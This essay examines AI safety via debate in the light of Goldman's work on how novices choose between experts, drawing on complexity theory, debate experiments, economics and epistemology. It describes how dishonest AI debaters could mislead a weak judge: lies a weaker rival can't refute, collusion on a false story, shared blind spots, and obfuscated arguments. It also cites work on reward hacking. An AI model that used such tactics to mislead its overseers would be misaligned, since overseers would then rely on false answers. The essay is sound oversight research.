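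In other games, the referee talks to each player in private. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit Uriel Feige, Adi Shamir and Moshe Tennenholtz with introducing these refereed games. In 1997, Feige and Joe Kilian showed that the referee can settle any question in PSPACE with one round of private questions, and any question in EXP with polynomially many rounds. EXP is the class of questions that a computer can answer in exponential time. It includes everything in PSPACE and, most researchers believe, much more. Letting each debater hear everything the other says may therefore limit the questions that the debate game can settle.

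The same idea can help someone who rents computing power from companies they don't trust. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum have a client give the same job to several servers. The client is guaranteed to find the right answer if at least one server is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype, Quin, for Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

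Suppose two servers run the same program for a million steps and report different results. They started in the same state, so they must diverge at some step. The client asks both for the state of the program after 500,000 steps. If the two states match, the servers diverge in the second half, and if they differ, the servers diverge in the first. The client keeps halving the range this way, and after about 20 questions it has found a single step where the servers diverge. It runs that step itself and sees which server got it wrong. The full state may be too big to send each time, so the servers send short fingerprints of it, made so that nobody can feasibly find two states with the same fingerprint.

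*Verde* (2025) applies this method to machine learning, where cryptographic proofs are slow. For a neural network with 125 million parameters, which is small by current standards, proving that one run was correct takes over a minute, and proving one training step takes about 15 minutes. With refereed delegation, the client pays for a second server but has to re-run only one step when the servers disagree.

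All of this depends on the servers having run the same program from the same starting point. Irving and colleagues note that their halving method for simulations works only if the simulation involves no chance. Two toxicologists who disagree about PCBs have not run the same program, and there may be no single step where their reasoning diverged. A similar difficulty arises when the dispute is about an AI model the judge cannot look inside. *Refereed Learning* (2025) examines that case, again with a weak judge and two advisers, one of whom is honest. It needs new methods because the known delegation protocols do not seem to apply directly.

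### How little the judge has to read

Human time is limited, so it also matters how much of a debate the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits that a judge must look at, including any bits of the question itself. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that always suffices. The transcript may be far longer.

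They prove that the number of bits needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. This class is slightly larger than PSPACE because the judge may also use a crib sheet of feasible length, which must be the same for all questions of a given length.

The proof adds a stage called cross-examination to the ordinary debate. Instead of the judge reading the whole transcript and running H on it, Alice writes out every step of H's calculation, and Bob points to one step that she got wrong. In the prime example, Alice would write out the test of whether 15 is prime. To save her claim, she would have to falsify a line, perhaps the remainder when 15 is divided by 3, and Bob would point to that line.

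If H's calculation has m elementary steps, Bob needs about log₂ m bits to identify the step he disputes. The judge reads those bits and three more, which give the step's two inputs and the output Alice claimed for it, for a total of about log₂ m + 3 bits. Bob wins if the output does not follow from the inputs.

For many questions the judge cannot do much better. Each bit it reads can send it to one of two places next, so with k lookups there are fewer than 2ᵏ places it could look. If there are fewer than n such places, the judge never reads some bit of the question, and it can give a wrong answer if the answer can depend on that bit. A question of a million bits, all of which can matter, therefore needs about 20 lookups.

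Brown-Cohen and colleagues also say that around 20 bits are enough for a million-bit question, however hard the problem. That is somewhat optimistic as a general rule, because their upper limit depends on the length of H's calculation. If H takes n² steps, m is 10¹² and the formula gives 43 bits, which is still tiny compared with the transcript.

Earlier work had reached an even lower number by not counting the bits of the question that the referee reads. Feigenbaum, with Anne Condon, Carsten Lund and Peter Shor, showed in the 1990s that a referee who tosses coins can decide any PSPACE question by reading a fixed number of bits of the transcript, however long the question is. The players have to write their moves in a special code, and the referee sometimes makes a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count the bits read from the question, and coin tosses then reduce the total very little.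 If all n bits of the question can matter, a judge who may err up to a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 lookups.

Cross-examination works because Alice and Bob both know H's program and can write out its steps. Nobody can write out the steps a human judge takes to reach a verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem how the number of lookups changes when the judge is a large language model or another system whose workings the debaters cannot use.

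## Is winning a debate game the same as dialectical superiority?

In the prime-counting debate, Alice falsely claimed that there are seven primes up to 16, and Bob challenged her at every split. She answered every time, ending with the claim that 15 is prime, so a novice who only counted unanswered points would have found nothing against her. She lost because the judge could work out that 15 is 3 × 5.

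A debater can win the formal game on one sentence, provided that the judge can check it. Goldman's novice has no such check and sees only who replied to what, so an expert can be dialectically superior throughout a debate in which the novice has not verified any sentence.

### Moving the dispute to something the judge can check

Goldman uses the predicted eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130 to explain how a novice could assess an expert's track record. The statement stays the same, and the novice becomes able to check it by waiting.

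The debate game instead replaces the esoteric statement with one the novice can check. Suppose two astronomers in the year 2000 disagree about whether the eclipse will happen. In a debate game, they would look for the first step at which their calculations differ, which might be a multiplication that a novice can do on paper. The prediction is still esoteric, but the astronomers have made their dispute depend on a step the novice can check 130 years before the eclipse. This fails if they differ over a measurement of the Moon's position, which the novice can't repeat. It also fails if both start from the same wrong measurement, because neither will dispute it and the debate won't reveal the error to the novice.

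Whether a statement is exoteric also depends on what the judge already knows. "15 is prime" is exoteric to anyone who can divide. If the judge were a child who can't, the debate would have to continue, perhaps until it reached the question of whether 15 counters can form three equal rows.

A judge may even be able to check a step without understanding the words in it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is on page 1729. The debaters narrow the dispute until they agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice still denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can see that she is wrong, just as anyone can see that a village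 with one baker, who has one wife, has only one baker's wife. Alice can't switch to a mistake on an earlier page, because she said that this was the first one.

In this example the premises remain esoteric, but the judge can check that they support the conclusion. The judge accepts the premises only because both debaters do. Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy, and ask whether people are good at checking inferences that use words they don't understand.

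### One flaw is enough

In competitive debating, speakers lose credit if they leave any of their opponents' arguments unanswered, and Goldman's novice compares two experts in a similar way. In the debate game, though, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, no matter how many others the opponent has made.

Debates need the one-flaw rule to stay short. Suppose an answer rests on three claims, each of those on three more, and so on for five levels. That makes 363 claims. If Alice had to defend all of them, the judge would have to read 363 statements. Under the one-flaw rule, Bob picks the claim he thinks is weakest at each level, and the judge reads about only those five. This works because Alice has said that her answer needs all of the claims. If she could drop one and keep the rest, refuting that claim would not settle the question, and Bob would have to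 challenge the others too.

The rule also discourages an expert from making many points, because each extra point gives her another way to lose the debate game. Without the rule, an expert who wants to impress a novice can make twenty quick points, knowing that her rival won't have time to answer them all.

The rule suits a mathematical proof much better than it suits the electrician's claim that PCBs caused his cancer, which rests on several studies, none of them decisive. Suppose PCBs are initially as likely as not to be the cause, and a toxicologist cites five independent studies, each with a result twice as likely if PCBs were the cause as if they were not. Together, the studies raise the odds that PCBs were the cause to 32 to 1, or about 97%. If her rival shows that one study is worthless, the odds fall to 16 to 1, or about 94%. She should still win the argument comfortably, but she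 would lose under a strict one-flaw rule.

Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it was overstated. The toxicologist would then claim only that each study doubles the odds. But the judge must then decide whether a mouse study should double the odds or barely change them, which is harder than dividing 15 by 3. They also suggest letting one debater summarise all the evidence while the other challenges any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the pieces of evidence combine by something as simple as addition, but they are unsure whether it works in general. They want experiments before anyone relies on such debates, since people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

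For questions of this kind, the whole exchange may be the better guide, because an expert can then lose a point without losing the argument. But the novice still has to decide how much each point matters, and that is usually esoteric too.

### What the judge is justified in believing

Once the judge has divided 15 by 3, its grounds for believing that 15 is not prime don't depend on either debater's reputation or performance, so its justification for this last step is direct. But it accepts the verdict on the total only because it assumes that both debaters chose the best moves available. This assumption is about the debaters rather than about primes, so the judge's justification for everything above the last step is indirect.

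A defender of the debate game might reply that the judge can follow the proof that the right side wins under optimal play. The judge would then have direct grounds for believing that if both debaters played optimally, the winner's answer is correct. But it would still need a reason to think that they did, which could come only from what it knows about the debaters.

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debates between AI systems, describes a stronger hope. Whenever people rely on an answer, someone should end up fully understanding why it is correct, without having to defer much to the model. The prime debate falls short of this because the judge fully understands why 15 is not prime but does not learn why the total is six rather than seven, and it defers to the debaters about which numbers it can ignore.

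Deferring in this way is risky if the debaters can't find the mistake themselves. *Debate update*, a post about the obfuscated arguments problem, suggests that judges may then be able to trust an argument only if checking steps at random would expose a flaw. An argument might pass this test because it is short, or because it would take many mistakes to make its conclusion false. In an argument with 1,000 steps, a random check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a single fatal mistake. If it takes 100 wrong steps to make the conclusion false, 30 random checks will find at least one of them about 96% of the time.

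### The Go spectator

Irving and colleagues make two different points about Go. Two players can debate whether the first player has a winning position by playing the game out, and the judge only has to check the rules and count the score. An amateur who can't evaluate the moves can also estimate which of two professionals is better by watching them play one game, because the winner is probably the better player.

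The amateur's estimate closely matches the first step of Goldman's indirect justification, the inference from performance to expertise. But a debate is supposed to show who held the winning position, and that person can be the weaker player. A professional who takes over a lost position against a beginner will usually win anyway. A spectator would be right to conclude from the win that the professional is the better player, but not that the position was good.

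Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose each player is equally likely to hold the winning position and, when the players are equally good, whoever holds it wins 80% of the time. A spectator should then be 80% confident that the winner held it. Now suppose Alice is much stronger than Bob and wins 98% of the time from a winning position and 85% from a losing one. If she wins, the spectator should be only about 54% confident that she held the winning position. If she loses, the spectator should be about 88% confident that Bob held it.

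The novice looks for a gap in ability between the two speakers as evidence, while the debate judge needs them to be equally able, because a gap could also explain the result. Irving and colleagues accept that if Alice is too strong, she may be able to tell lies that Bob can't refute, and they rely on self-play to keep the two sides equal. Even between equal debaters, speaking first or second may give one side an advantage. They suggest holding two debates with the order reversed, or compensating one side with points, as Go players do.

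Players could also swap positions and play again. If the same position wins both games, that suggests it was the better position, whereas two wins for the same player suggest that the player was more skilled. Human experts rarely swap positions. Two toxicologists could each argue the other's case, but the novice would then have to guess how hard they were trying.

### What commitment adds

The only formal experiment that Irving and colleagues reported in 2018 used pictures of handwritten digits from a standard collection called MNIST, with no human judges and no language. Two programs saw the whole picture, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns choosing pixels to reveal to the judge, a small neural network, until it had seen four or six. They could not lie about the pixels and could show only those that contained part of the digit. The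 researchers had trained the judge to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels.

In one version, the liar could change which wrong digit it argued for. The judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one. In the other, the liar had to name a wrong digit at the start, and the judge only compared that digit with the correct one. To keep this from being too easy for the honest side, the researchers tried all nine wrong digits for each picture and counted the liar as the winner if any of them fooled the judge.

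| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, liar can shift | Honest side wins, liar must commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment helps the honest side because it knows what it has to refute. If the liar has said "8", the honest side can use all of its pixels against an 8, but if the liar can change its answer, the same pixels may not rule out a 9. Commitment also reduced the advantage of moving last. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest side won 81.5% of the time when it moved last and 67.4% when it moved first. With commitment, the figures were 90.4% and 87.4%.

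The lies that still worked were mostly about a few digits, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because the honest side could not reveal blank pixels, so it could not rule out an 8 by showing a gap where an 8 would have a line. A debater can therefore be right, and know why, but lose because the rules don't let them show it.

Goldman's description of dialectical superiority includes no rule that commits experts to their earlier answers. An expert could answer one objection by saying that the mouse studies are sound, and the next by saying that studies of mice prove nothing about people. A novice who only checks whether each objection received a reply would credit her with both. The novice could easily ask both experts to state their positions first and count any change against them. The experiment gives some reason to expect this to help,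 but it doesn't show how much, because the programs, unlike toxicologists, could not lie about their evidence.

Irving and colleagues also built a game for people, which they tried only informally. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. They can say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel during the debate. If Alice says a certain spot is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can win by revealing that pixel. If he doesn't, he has in effect admitted that she is right. An unanswered point is strong evidence in this game because the judge knows that Bob could easily have disproved it if it was false. When an expert leaves a point unanswered, Goldman's novice seldom knows whether the expert could have disproved it so easily.

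### Subjects with no exoteric end point

Some subjects may have nothing that corresponds to a pixel. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if only experts can recognise other experts in it. Such a field has no test that outsiders can use, and no links to another field that has one. Particle physics is not an island, because nuclear engineers depend on it and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics probably are islands. Someone with poor moral judgment won't recognise good moral advice, and no other field depends on the verdicts of jazz critics.

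Nguyen also suggests that outsiders have no test for number theory, since he can't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. The debate game gives some reason to doubt this. An outsider who can't assess a finished proof may still be able to assess the one step that a rival mathematician says is wrong, so a second expert can give the outsider a test.

This is much less likely to work for free jazz. If two critics disagree about a solo, they can narrow the dispute to a single phrase, but judging whether the phrase is any good still takes someone who understands free jazz. The judge has to rely on their own taste, and the debate will favour whichever critic shares it. Nguyen describes a similar trap for people who choose their own advisers. Someone whose moral views are badly wrong will tend to pick advisers who make them worse, even if they choose conscientiously.

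Many questions fall between these extremes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses research tasks that are hard to supervise because they depend on judgment, such as deciding how much an experiment reveals about whether an AI system is scheming. Breaking up such a task leaves some parts that are easy to check and others on which human experts still disagree. Breaking it up can help if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but it is an open question how often that is true.

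Experiments have so far revealed little about this question. Researchers need to know the right answer to score a judge, so they have mostly used questions that have one, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* observes. The only exception it mentions measured how persuasive debaters were relative to their own prior beliefs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate on mathematics problems and warns that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk on subjective questions.

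### Checking a single expert

A person who consults one AI model has no rival to point out its errors. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask what the person would then have to be able to check. They count a check as evidence only if the person can carry it out and it has a known chance of exposing an error if there is one, whatever the model says.

In their main example, a model draws up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists everything that would have to be true, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and checks items from the list at random. If Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the organiser can reject the schedule as soon as that item comes up. Accepting a schedule takes many more checks. Suppose there are 100 items, and the organiser does each check correctly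 90% of the time. If there is one conflict and a botched check always passes, the schedule passes each check with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.01, or 99.1%. The organiser therefore needs more than 300 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting it below 5%. If botched checks always failed instead, even a perfect schedule would almost never pass that many checks.

A rival that had noticed Lee's conflict could point it out, and the organiser could check it with one comparison. If the rival found nothing, the organiser would have to trust that it had looked properly. Random checks don't require this trust, because the chance of catching a mistake depends on the list and the random choice. A debate therefore saves the judge a lot of work, but it does so by relying on the debaters' skill.

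Several small checks can also be safer than one thorough check that is hard to carry out. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking a product of two matrices (tables of numbers) with the same total effort. With the error rates they assume, someone who redoes the whole multiplication has up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong answer. Five quick random tests, each catching a wrong answer at least half the time if done correctly, reduce this to 3.3%.

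Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether people can reliably make such checks. They also warn that checking a claim against a source does not show that the source is correct. They allow that dialogue may still be useful for contested judgments, personal preferences and creative work, but their guarantees do not cover these.

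## What becomes of numbers, credentials, interests and track records?

A juror who cannot follow the toxicology can still ask what other toxicologists think, where the two experts trained, who is paying them and how often they have been right before. These are the other four kinds of evidence on Goldman's list. The judge in a debate game has only the debaters' words, so the game has to do without this evidence or replace it.

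### When a second opinion counts

Counting the experts on each side, an obvious way to choose between two experts, doesn't help when the supporters believe whatever their expert believes. Goldman gives the example of a guru with such followers. Even a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word, just as a rumour becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it.

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show why. Let C be a claim, let X mean that one expert believes it, and let Y mean that another expert does. Their agreement is worth

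[P(X | C) ÷ P(X | not C)] × [P(Y | X and C) ÷ P(Y | X and not C)],

where P(X | C) is the probability that the first expert believes the claim if it is true. The left-hand bracket is the evidence from the first expert alone, and the right-hand bracket is what the second expert adds. If the second expert blindly follows the first, both probabilities in the right-hand bracket are 1 and the agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if the second expert follows the first only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the percentage is the same whether the claim is true or false.

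Suppose the first expert believes true claims of this kind 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. If he believes a claim, a novice who began undecided should become 80% confident in it. If the second expert agrees with the first 80% of the time when the claim is true and 40% when it is false, her agreement should raise the novice's confidence to about 89%. If she agrees 80% of the time in either case, the novice's confidence should stay at 80%.

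The second expert can add something by running her own experiment, but also by listening to the first expert's reasons, thinking of objections he missed, and finding answers to them. A small group of careful experts can therefore outweigh a large group of followers. Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists if they came to outnumber evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

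In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) uses the name "non-independence principle" for the idea that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing, and argues that the principle is not true in general. He thinks that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing. He agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but offers a qualified defence of counting experts.

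An argument by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, which Barnett discusses in *Belief Dependence*, shows how a copied opinion might count as evidence. In a logic exam, Chad copies Beth's answer. If he would have copied anyone, a third student who peeks at both answers learns nothing more from Chad's. But if he first made sure that Beth was good at logic, his copying is evidence about Beth. Suppose Beth is equally likely to be good at logic, in which case she is right 90% of the time, or to be guessing, in which case she is right half the time. If Chad knows which, and copies her only if she is good, he will copy 64% of her right answers and 17% of her wrong ones.

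Goldman's formula gives Chad's answer some weight in this case, so Goldman could reply that Chad was never wholly dependent on Beth. The opinions of a guru's followers would also carry some weight if the followers would have left a worse guru. The dispute is partly about what "dependent" means, and it casts more doubt on the guru example than on the formula.

Barnett thinks the weight of an agreement depends on whether anyone could have predicted it. If two people were certain to agree, their shared belief is no better as evidence than the belief of one of them. In his example, Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people go by the chickens' strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. When Dawn calls a chicken female and the millions call it male, an onlooker should be equally confident in either answer, because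 the millions all used the same method.

### Silence as agreement

The debate game has no crowd of experts to count, but it constantly relies on agreement between the two debaters. A statement stands if neither of them challenges it. In the debate about free functors, the judge could not understand three of the premises but accepted them because neither debater disputed them.

Goldman's formula gives the value of this silence if the rival takes the place of the second expert. If the rival leaves 95% of true statements and 10% of false ones unchallenged, silence multiplies the odds that a statement is true by 9.5. If both debaters share a blind spot on some subject, so that the rival leaves 80% of false statements about it unchallenged, silence multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

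The difference grows when an argument has several premises. A judge who is 80% confident in each of three unrelated premises should be only 51% confident that all three are true. If the rival challenges none of them, the judge's confidence should rise to about 93% when the rival is alert, but only to 56% when the rival has the blind spot.

A blind spot weakens challenges as evidence less than it weakens silence. The alert rival challenges 90% of false statements and 5% of true ones, so a challenge multiplies the odds that a statement is false by 18. The rival with the blind spot challenges 20% of false statements and 5% of true ones, so a challenge still multiplies those odds by 4. The judge can also look more closely at a statement once someone has challenged it. A shared blind spot therefore does most of its harm when the debaters say nothing, and the judge can't detect it from the transcript.

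The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may treat two experts' opinions as independent unless there is evidence that they are not. Goldman replied that people in one field very often share influences. In self-play, the debaters are copies of one model and share all their influences, so shared blind spots are likely. If the model has learned something false about PCBs, both copies will have the same error.

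Still, a copy differs from a blind follower because it wins by finding faults. A model trying to attack an answer may notice a mistake it would have made when answering. It would then resemble the expert who looks for objections her colleague missed. Only experiments can show how often this happens, and so whether the figure for unchallenged falsehoods is nearer to 10% or 80%.

Irving and colleagues consider letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers a model computes internally. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. It would not expose a shared mistake, because neither debater would be lying. Debaters built from different models might share fewer blind spots, but one might then win because it is the stronger debater.

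Another way to get evidence from agreement is to keep the experts apart. If two students say a flat tyre made them miss an exam, a teacher can ask each separately which tyre it was. If they invented the story and did not rehearse this question, their answers will match only about one time in four. Complexity theorists study proof systems of this kind, in which a verifier questions several provers who may plan together beforehand but cannot confer once the questions begin. In 1990 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that two such provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and, most researchers believe, much more.

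Those provers are on the same side, and the verifier checks their answers against each other. Each debater hears everything the other says, so the judge relies on their incentive to expose each other's errors. The theorem holds even if the provers are identical, because the verifier's random questions are very likely to expose a false claim. But the claim has to be in a special mathematical form. If a juror separately asked two copies of a model about PCBs, both would probably make the same mistake.

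### Credentials for debaters and for judges

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A university awards a degree when its examiners believe the student has mastered what they consider the field's fundamental methods and basic facts. A doctorate in toxicology therefore shows that some toxicologists agreed with its holder about a good deal, and it is no more reliable than their judgment. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, which value credentials highly but whose expertise Dawes's evidence casts into serious doubt.

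The rules of the debate game don't depend on who is speaking, and debaters that are copies of one model have the same credentials anyway. But someone who later consults the trained system without a debate has to rely on its training, which works like a credential. That user has to trust the people who wrote the judge's instructions, set the length of the debates and chose the judge, much as a patient trusts the medical school that examined their doctor.

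Irving and colleagues also suggest something like credentials for judges. People may differ in how well they judge debates, and the designers could give more weight to the better judges. Psychologists have found, for example, that tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predict how much people's existing beliefs sway their assessment of an argument. Whoever chooses such a test acts as one of Goldman's meta-experts.

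Debaters can also cite credentials, for example by saying that a professor of toxicology agrees with them. This may work well on AI judges. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four language models questions on reading, reasoning and morality, together with answers that supposedly came from friends, human experts or other language models. The models conformed significantly more to answers attributed to human experts, even when those answers were wrong.

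*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) compared endorsements from people of different ranks, such as medical students and board-certified physicians. The models' answers shifted more when the endorser ranked higher. When high-ranking people endorsed wrong answers, the models also became more confident in their mistakes. Models that reason at length before answering were about as susceptible as the others.

In a debate, unlike in either experiment, the rival could reply that the professor does not exist. But a judge who cannot look the professor up could not settle that dispute either. The designers could forbid appeals to authority, or allow debaters to quote only from documents the judge can open.

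### Paying the experts to disagree

Goldman thinks a novice should favour the expert with less reason to lie, and he notes that interests can distort sincere opinions too. He cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may mostly sponsor studies of drugs that already look promising. Even so, a reader should give a favourable result less weight if a drug company paid for the study.

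A bias that a whole field shares is harder for a novice to detect. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence. Asking more experts in the field or checking their degrees will not help.

Goldman's novice has to discover the experts' interests, whereas the designers of a debate game choose the debaters' interests. One debater gains exactly what the other loses, so the judge knows that both are biased and in which direction. Irving and colleagues reject the alternative of rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, because the designers have no independent test of honesty and the debaters could collude on a consistent but false story.

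Economists have studied when interested parties reveal the truth. Suppose a car dealer has an inspection certificate with a grade from 1 to 5, which he can hide but not forge. A sceptical buyer assumes a hidden grade is a 1, so any dealer with a 2 or higher will show the certificate, since his car would otherwise look worse than it is. The buyer learns the grade without a rival dealer's help. A more trusting buyer, who assumes a hidden grade is a 3, will overpay for cars graded 1 or 2, because their dealers will hide the certificate. This buyer would benefit from a rival dealer who has seen the certificate and can produce it whenever the grade is bad.

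*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) reaches similar conclusions about verifiable information in general. A listener who is well informed and strategically sophisticated may not need the parties to compete. If the listener lacks either quality, competition is not generally enough, but it can largely compensate when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The condition that matters, as Gentzkow and Kamenica describe it, is that whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the listener to know it.

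Two debaters meet this condition if one of them is defending the right answer, but not if both are wrong. If Alice says there are seven primes up to 16 and Bob says there are eight, neither gains when the judge learns that there are six. To avoid this, the debate game relies on debaters being free to choose their answers, since a debater who knew the right answer would have chosen it. Two toxicologists whose whole field exaggerates its evidence also fail the condition, because both would lose by admitting the exaggeration.

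In the car example, the dealer can hide the certificate but cannot lie about it. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, examines what happens when lying is possible. Two fully informed advisers with opposed interests each report a number to a decision maker, who wants to choose one option if the true number is positive and the other if it is negative. The decision maker learns the truth if the advisers cannot lie, but learns nothing from their reports if they can lie without penalty.

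Vaccari mainly studies the case between these, where advisers can lie but lose more by telling bigger lies. Each adviser then tells the truth some of the time and exaggerates the rest, and the decision maker sometimes chooses wrongly. If the advisers are evenly matched, she follows the one who makes the more extreme report. This makes sense because the adviser on the right side needs a smaller lie to make such a report. If the true number is 2, reporting 4 exaggerates it by 2, but reporting −4 is a lie of 6.

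All three cases can arise in debate games. Debaters could not lie about the pixels they revealed, but they can lie freely about a coin toss the judge will never see. In an ordinary argument, a debater is penalised for a lie only if the rival can expose it and the judge can recognise that the rival has done so. Opposed payoffs give the rival a motive to expose lies, but not the ability. Vaccari also counts lost reputation as a penalty for lying. A toxicologist caught lying may never testify again, whereas a debater in a one-off game loses only that game.

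Rewarding debaters for winning can also encourage bad behaviour. A debater who is losing may as well try a wild claim, just as a Go player who is behind may start a large fight. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge give graded scores instead of naming a winner, so that debaters have no reason to take gambles that lower their average score. They also consider using a new pair of debaters at each step, since a debater would then have no reason to defend a false statement made by an earlier one. But the judge would have to decide who did better at each step, which may be much harder than judging the debate as a whole.

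### What the listener has to understand

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, look for the rules of debate that lead a listener with little time to make the fewest mistakes. Five equally important facts bear on a decision. Each fact favours one of two debaters, Alice or Bob, so there are 32 possible combinations. The listener wants to side with whoever has at least three facts in their favour. Both debaters know all five facts and neither can lie, but there is time for only two arguments.

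Suppose only Alice speaks, and she wins if she can show any two facts in her favour. The listener is then wrong in the ten cases where she has exactly two. A better rule puts facts 1 to 3 in one group and facts 4 and 5 in another, and requires two facts from the same group. If Alice has three facts in her favour, at least two must be in the same group, so she still wins whenever she should, and she wins wrongly in only four cases.

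When Alice and Bob get one argument each, the order matters. If they speak at the same time, the best rule produces an average of five mistakes over the 32 cases. If Bob hears Alice's argument before he replies, the best rule produces three. This rule looks strange because Bob can win only with a particular reply. If Alice cites fact 1, he must cite fact 2, and if she cites fact 3, he must cite fact 4. Any other reply is just as true and important, but it suggests that Bob couldn't cite the required fact.

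Goldman's novice, who checks whether each point received an answer, would do badly here. In 30 of the 32 cases, each debater has at least one fact to cite, so Bob will nearly always have a reply, and the useful evidence is which reply he gives.

People seem to have some intuition for this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels was better. An opponent has cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the student can reply with an equally good report on Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% of 58 students thought Wednesday's was the better reply. Someone who skips Wednesday seems to be admitting that Wednesday's report favours the other side.

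They also mention a rule that produces no mistakes. Alice lists three facts that she says favour her, and Bob wins if he can show that one of them favours him. This is the one-flaw rule on a small scale, and the listener has to check only one fact. The rule works because Bob knows all five facts. If he shared a false belief with Alice about one of the facts on her list, he would not challenge it, and she could win when she should have lost.

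### Records of truth and records of wins

Track records, perhaps the best source on Goldman's list, depend on results that a novice can check afterwards. Someone who cannot repair a car can still see that it runs after a mechanic has worked on it. Luck is an especially poor explanation for success when there were many possible answers. Someone guessing at yes-or-no questions will get ten in a row right about once in a thousand attempts, but a doctor picking at random among ten thousand medicines would find the only one that works once in ten thousand. Novices can also trust people whom proven experts have trained or recommended. But a juror cannot leave the courtroom to collect the witnesses' records.

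Training by debate produces a very long record, but only of wins before a judge. With the judge who believes that 15 is prime, a debater could win every debate about how many primes there are up to 16 and be wrong every time. Similarly, a trial lawyer's record may help a defendant choose a lawyer, but it does not show which of the lawyer's clients were innocent.

To get a record of true answers, the designers can test the trained system on questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, such as how many primes there are up to a million (78,498). Unlike the juror, they can ask as many questions as they like. If the system answers 18 out of 20 correctly, its real success rate could easily be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If it answers 900 out of 1,000, the rate is probably within two percentage points of 90%.

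Such tests can also replace some of the invented figures. The designers can count how often the debater with the right answer wins before a particular judge, and how often false statements go unchallenged. If the debaters let 80% of known falsehoods about chemistry pass, the designers have found a blind spot. These results carry over only to questions that resemble the test questions, and it is hard to know whether questions that nobody can yet answer resemble them. A partial remedy is to ask the system for predictions now and score them later, as one would with the astronomer who predicts an eclipse.

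In Goldman's problem, track records help the novice because one expert's may be better than the other's. In the debate game, Alice and Bob are identical debaters and have the same record, so even an excellent one can't help the judge decide which of them to believe. It can still help a user decide how far to trust the system.

Records may therefore be more useful to someone who consults a single model and has no debate to follow. Work on trust in AI systems as sources of knowledge has started to draw on Goldman. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), for example, cites his paper. A user can apply his criteria by asking how often the model has been right about similar questions, what its maker stands to gain from the answer, and whether models trained on different data agree.

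But relying on good records can backfire when a whole community does it. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin, updated her beliefs with some error, and could see how well everyone had predicted earlier tosses. In one version, the scientists relied only on their own tosses, while in the other they also took account of the beliefs of colleagues with the best records. The scientists in the second version ended up less accurate overall, and a scientist's prestige became a poorer guide to her accuracy.

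Huang attributes this to premature convergence, in which the community settles too early on the opinions of a few people. The records were accurate and public, but using them made the scientists less independent. If most people came to rely on the AI model with the best record, their agreement would be little better evidence than that of the guru's followers.

| Source of evidence | What the novice does with it | What the debate game does with it |
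|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Compares how well the experts answer each other | Uses it, and narrows the dispute to a claim the judge can check |
| Agreement of other experts | Counts them, allowing for dependence | Replaces it with the rival's failure to object |
| Credentials and appraisals | Relies on the judgment of meta-experts | Drops it for the debaters, so that trust moves to the designers and the judge |
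| Interests and biases | Discovers them and favours the less biased expert | Replaces it by giving the debaters opposite interests |
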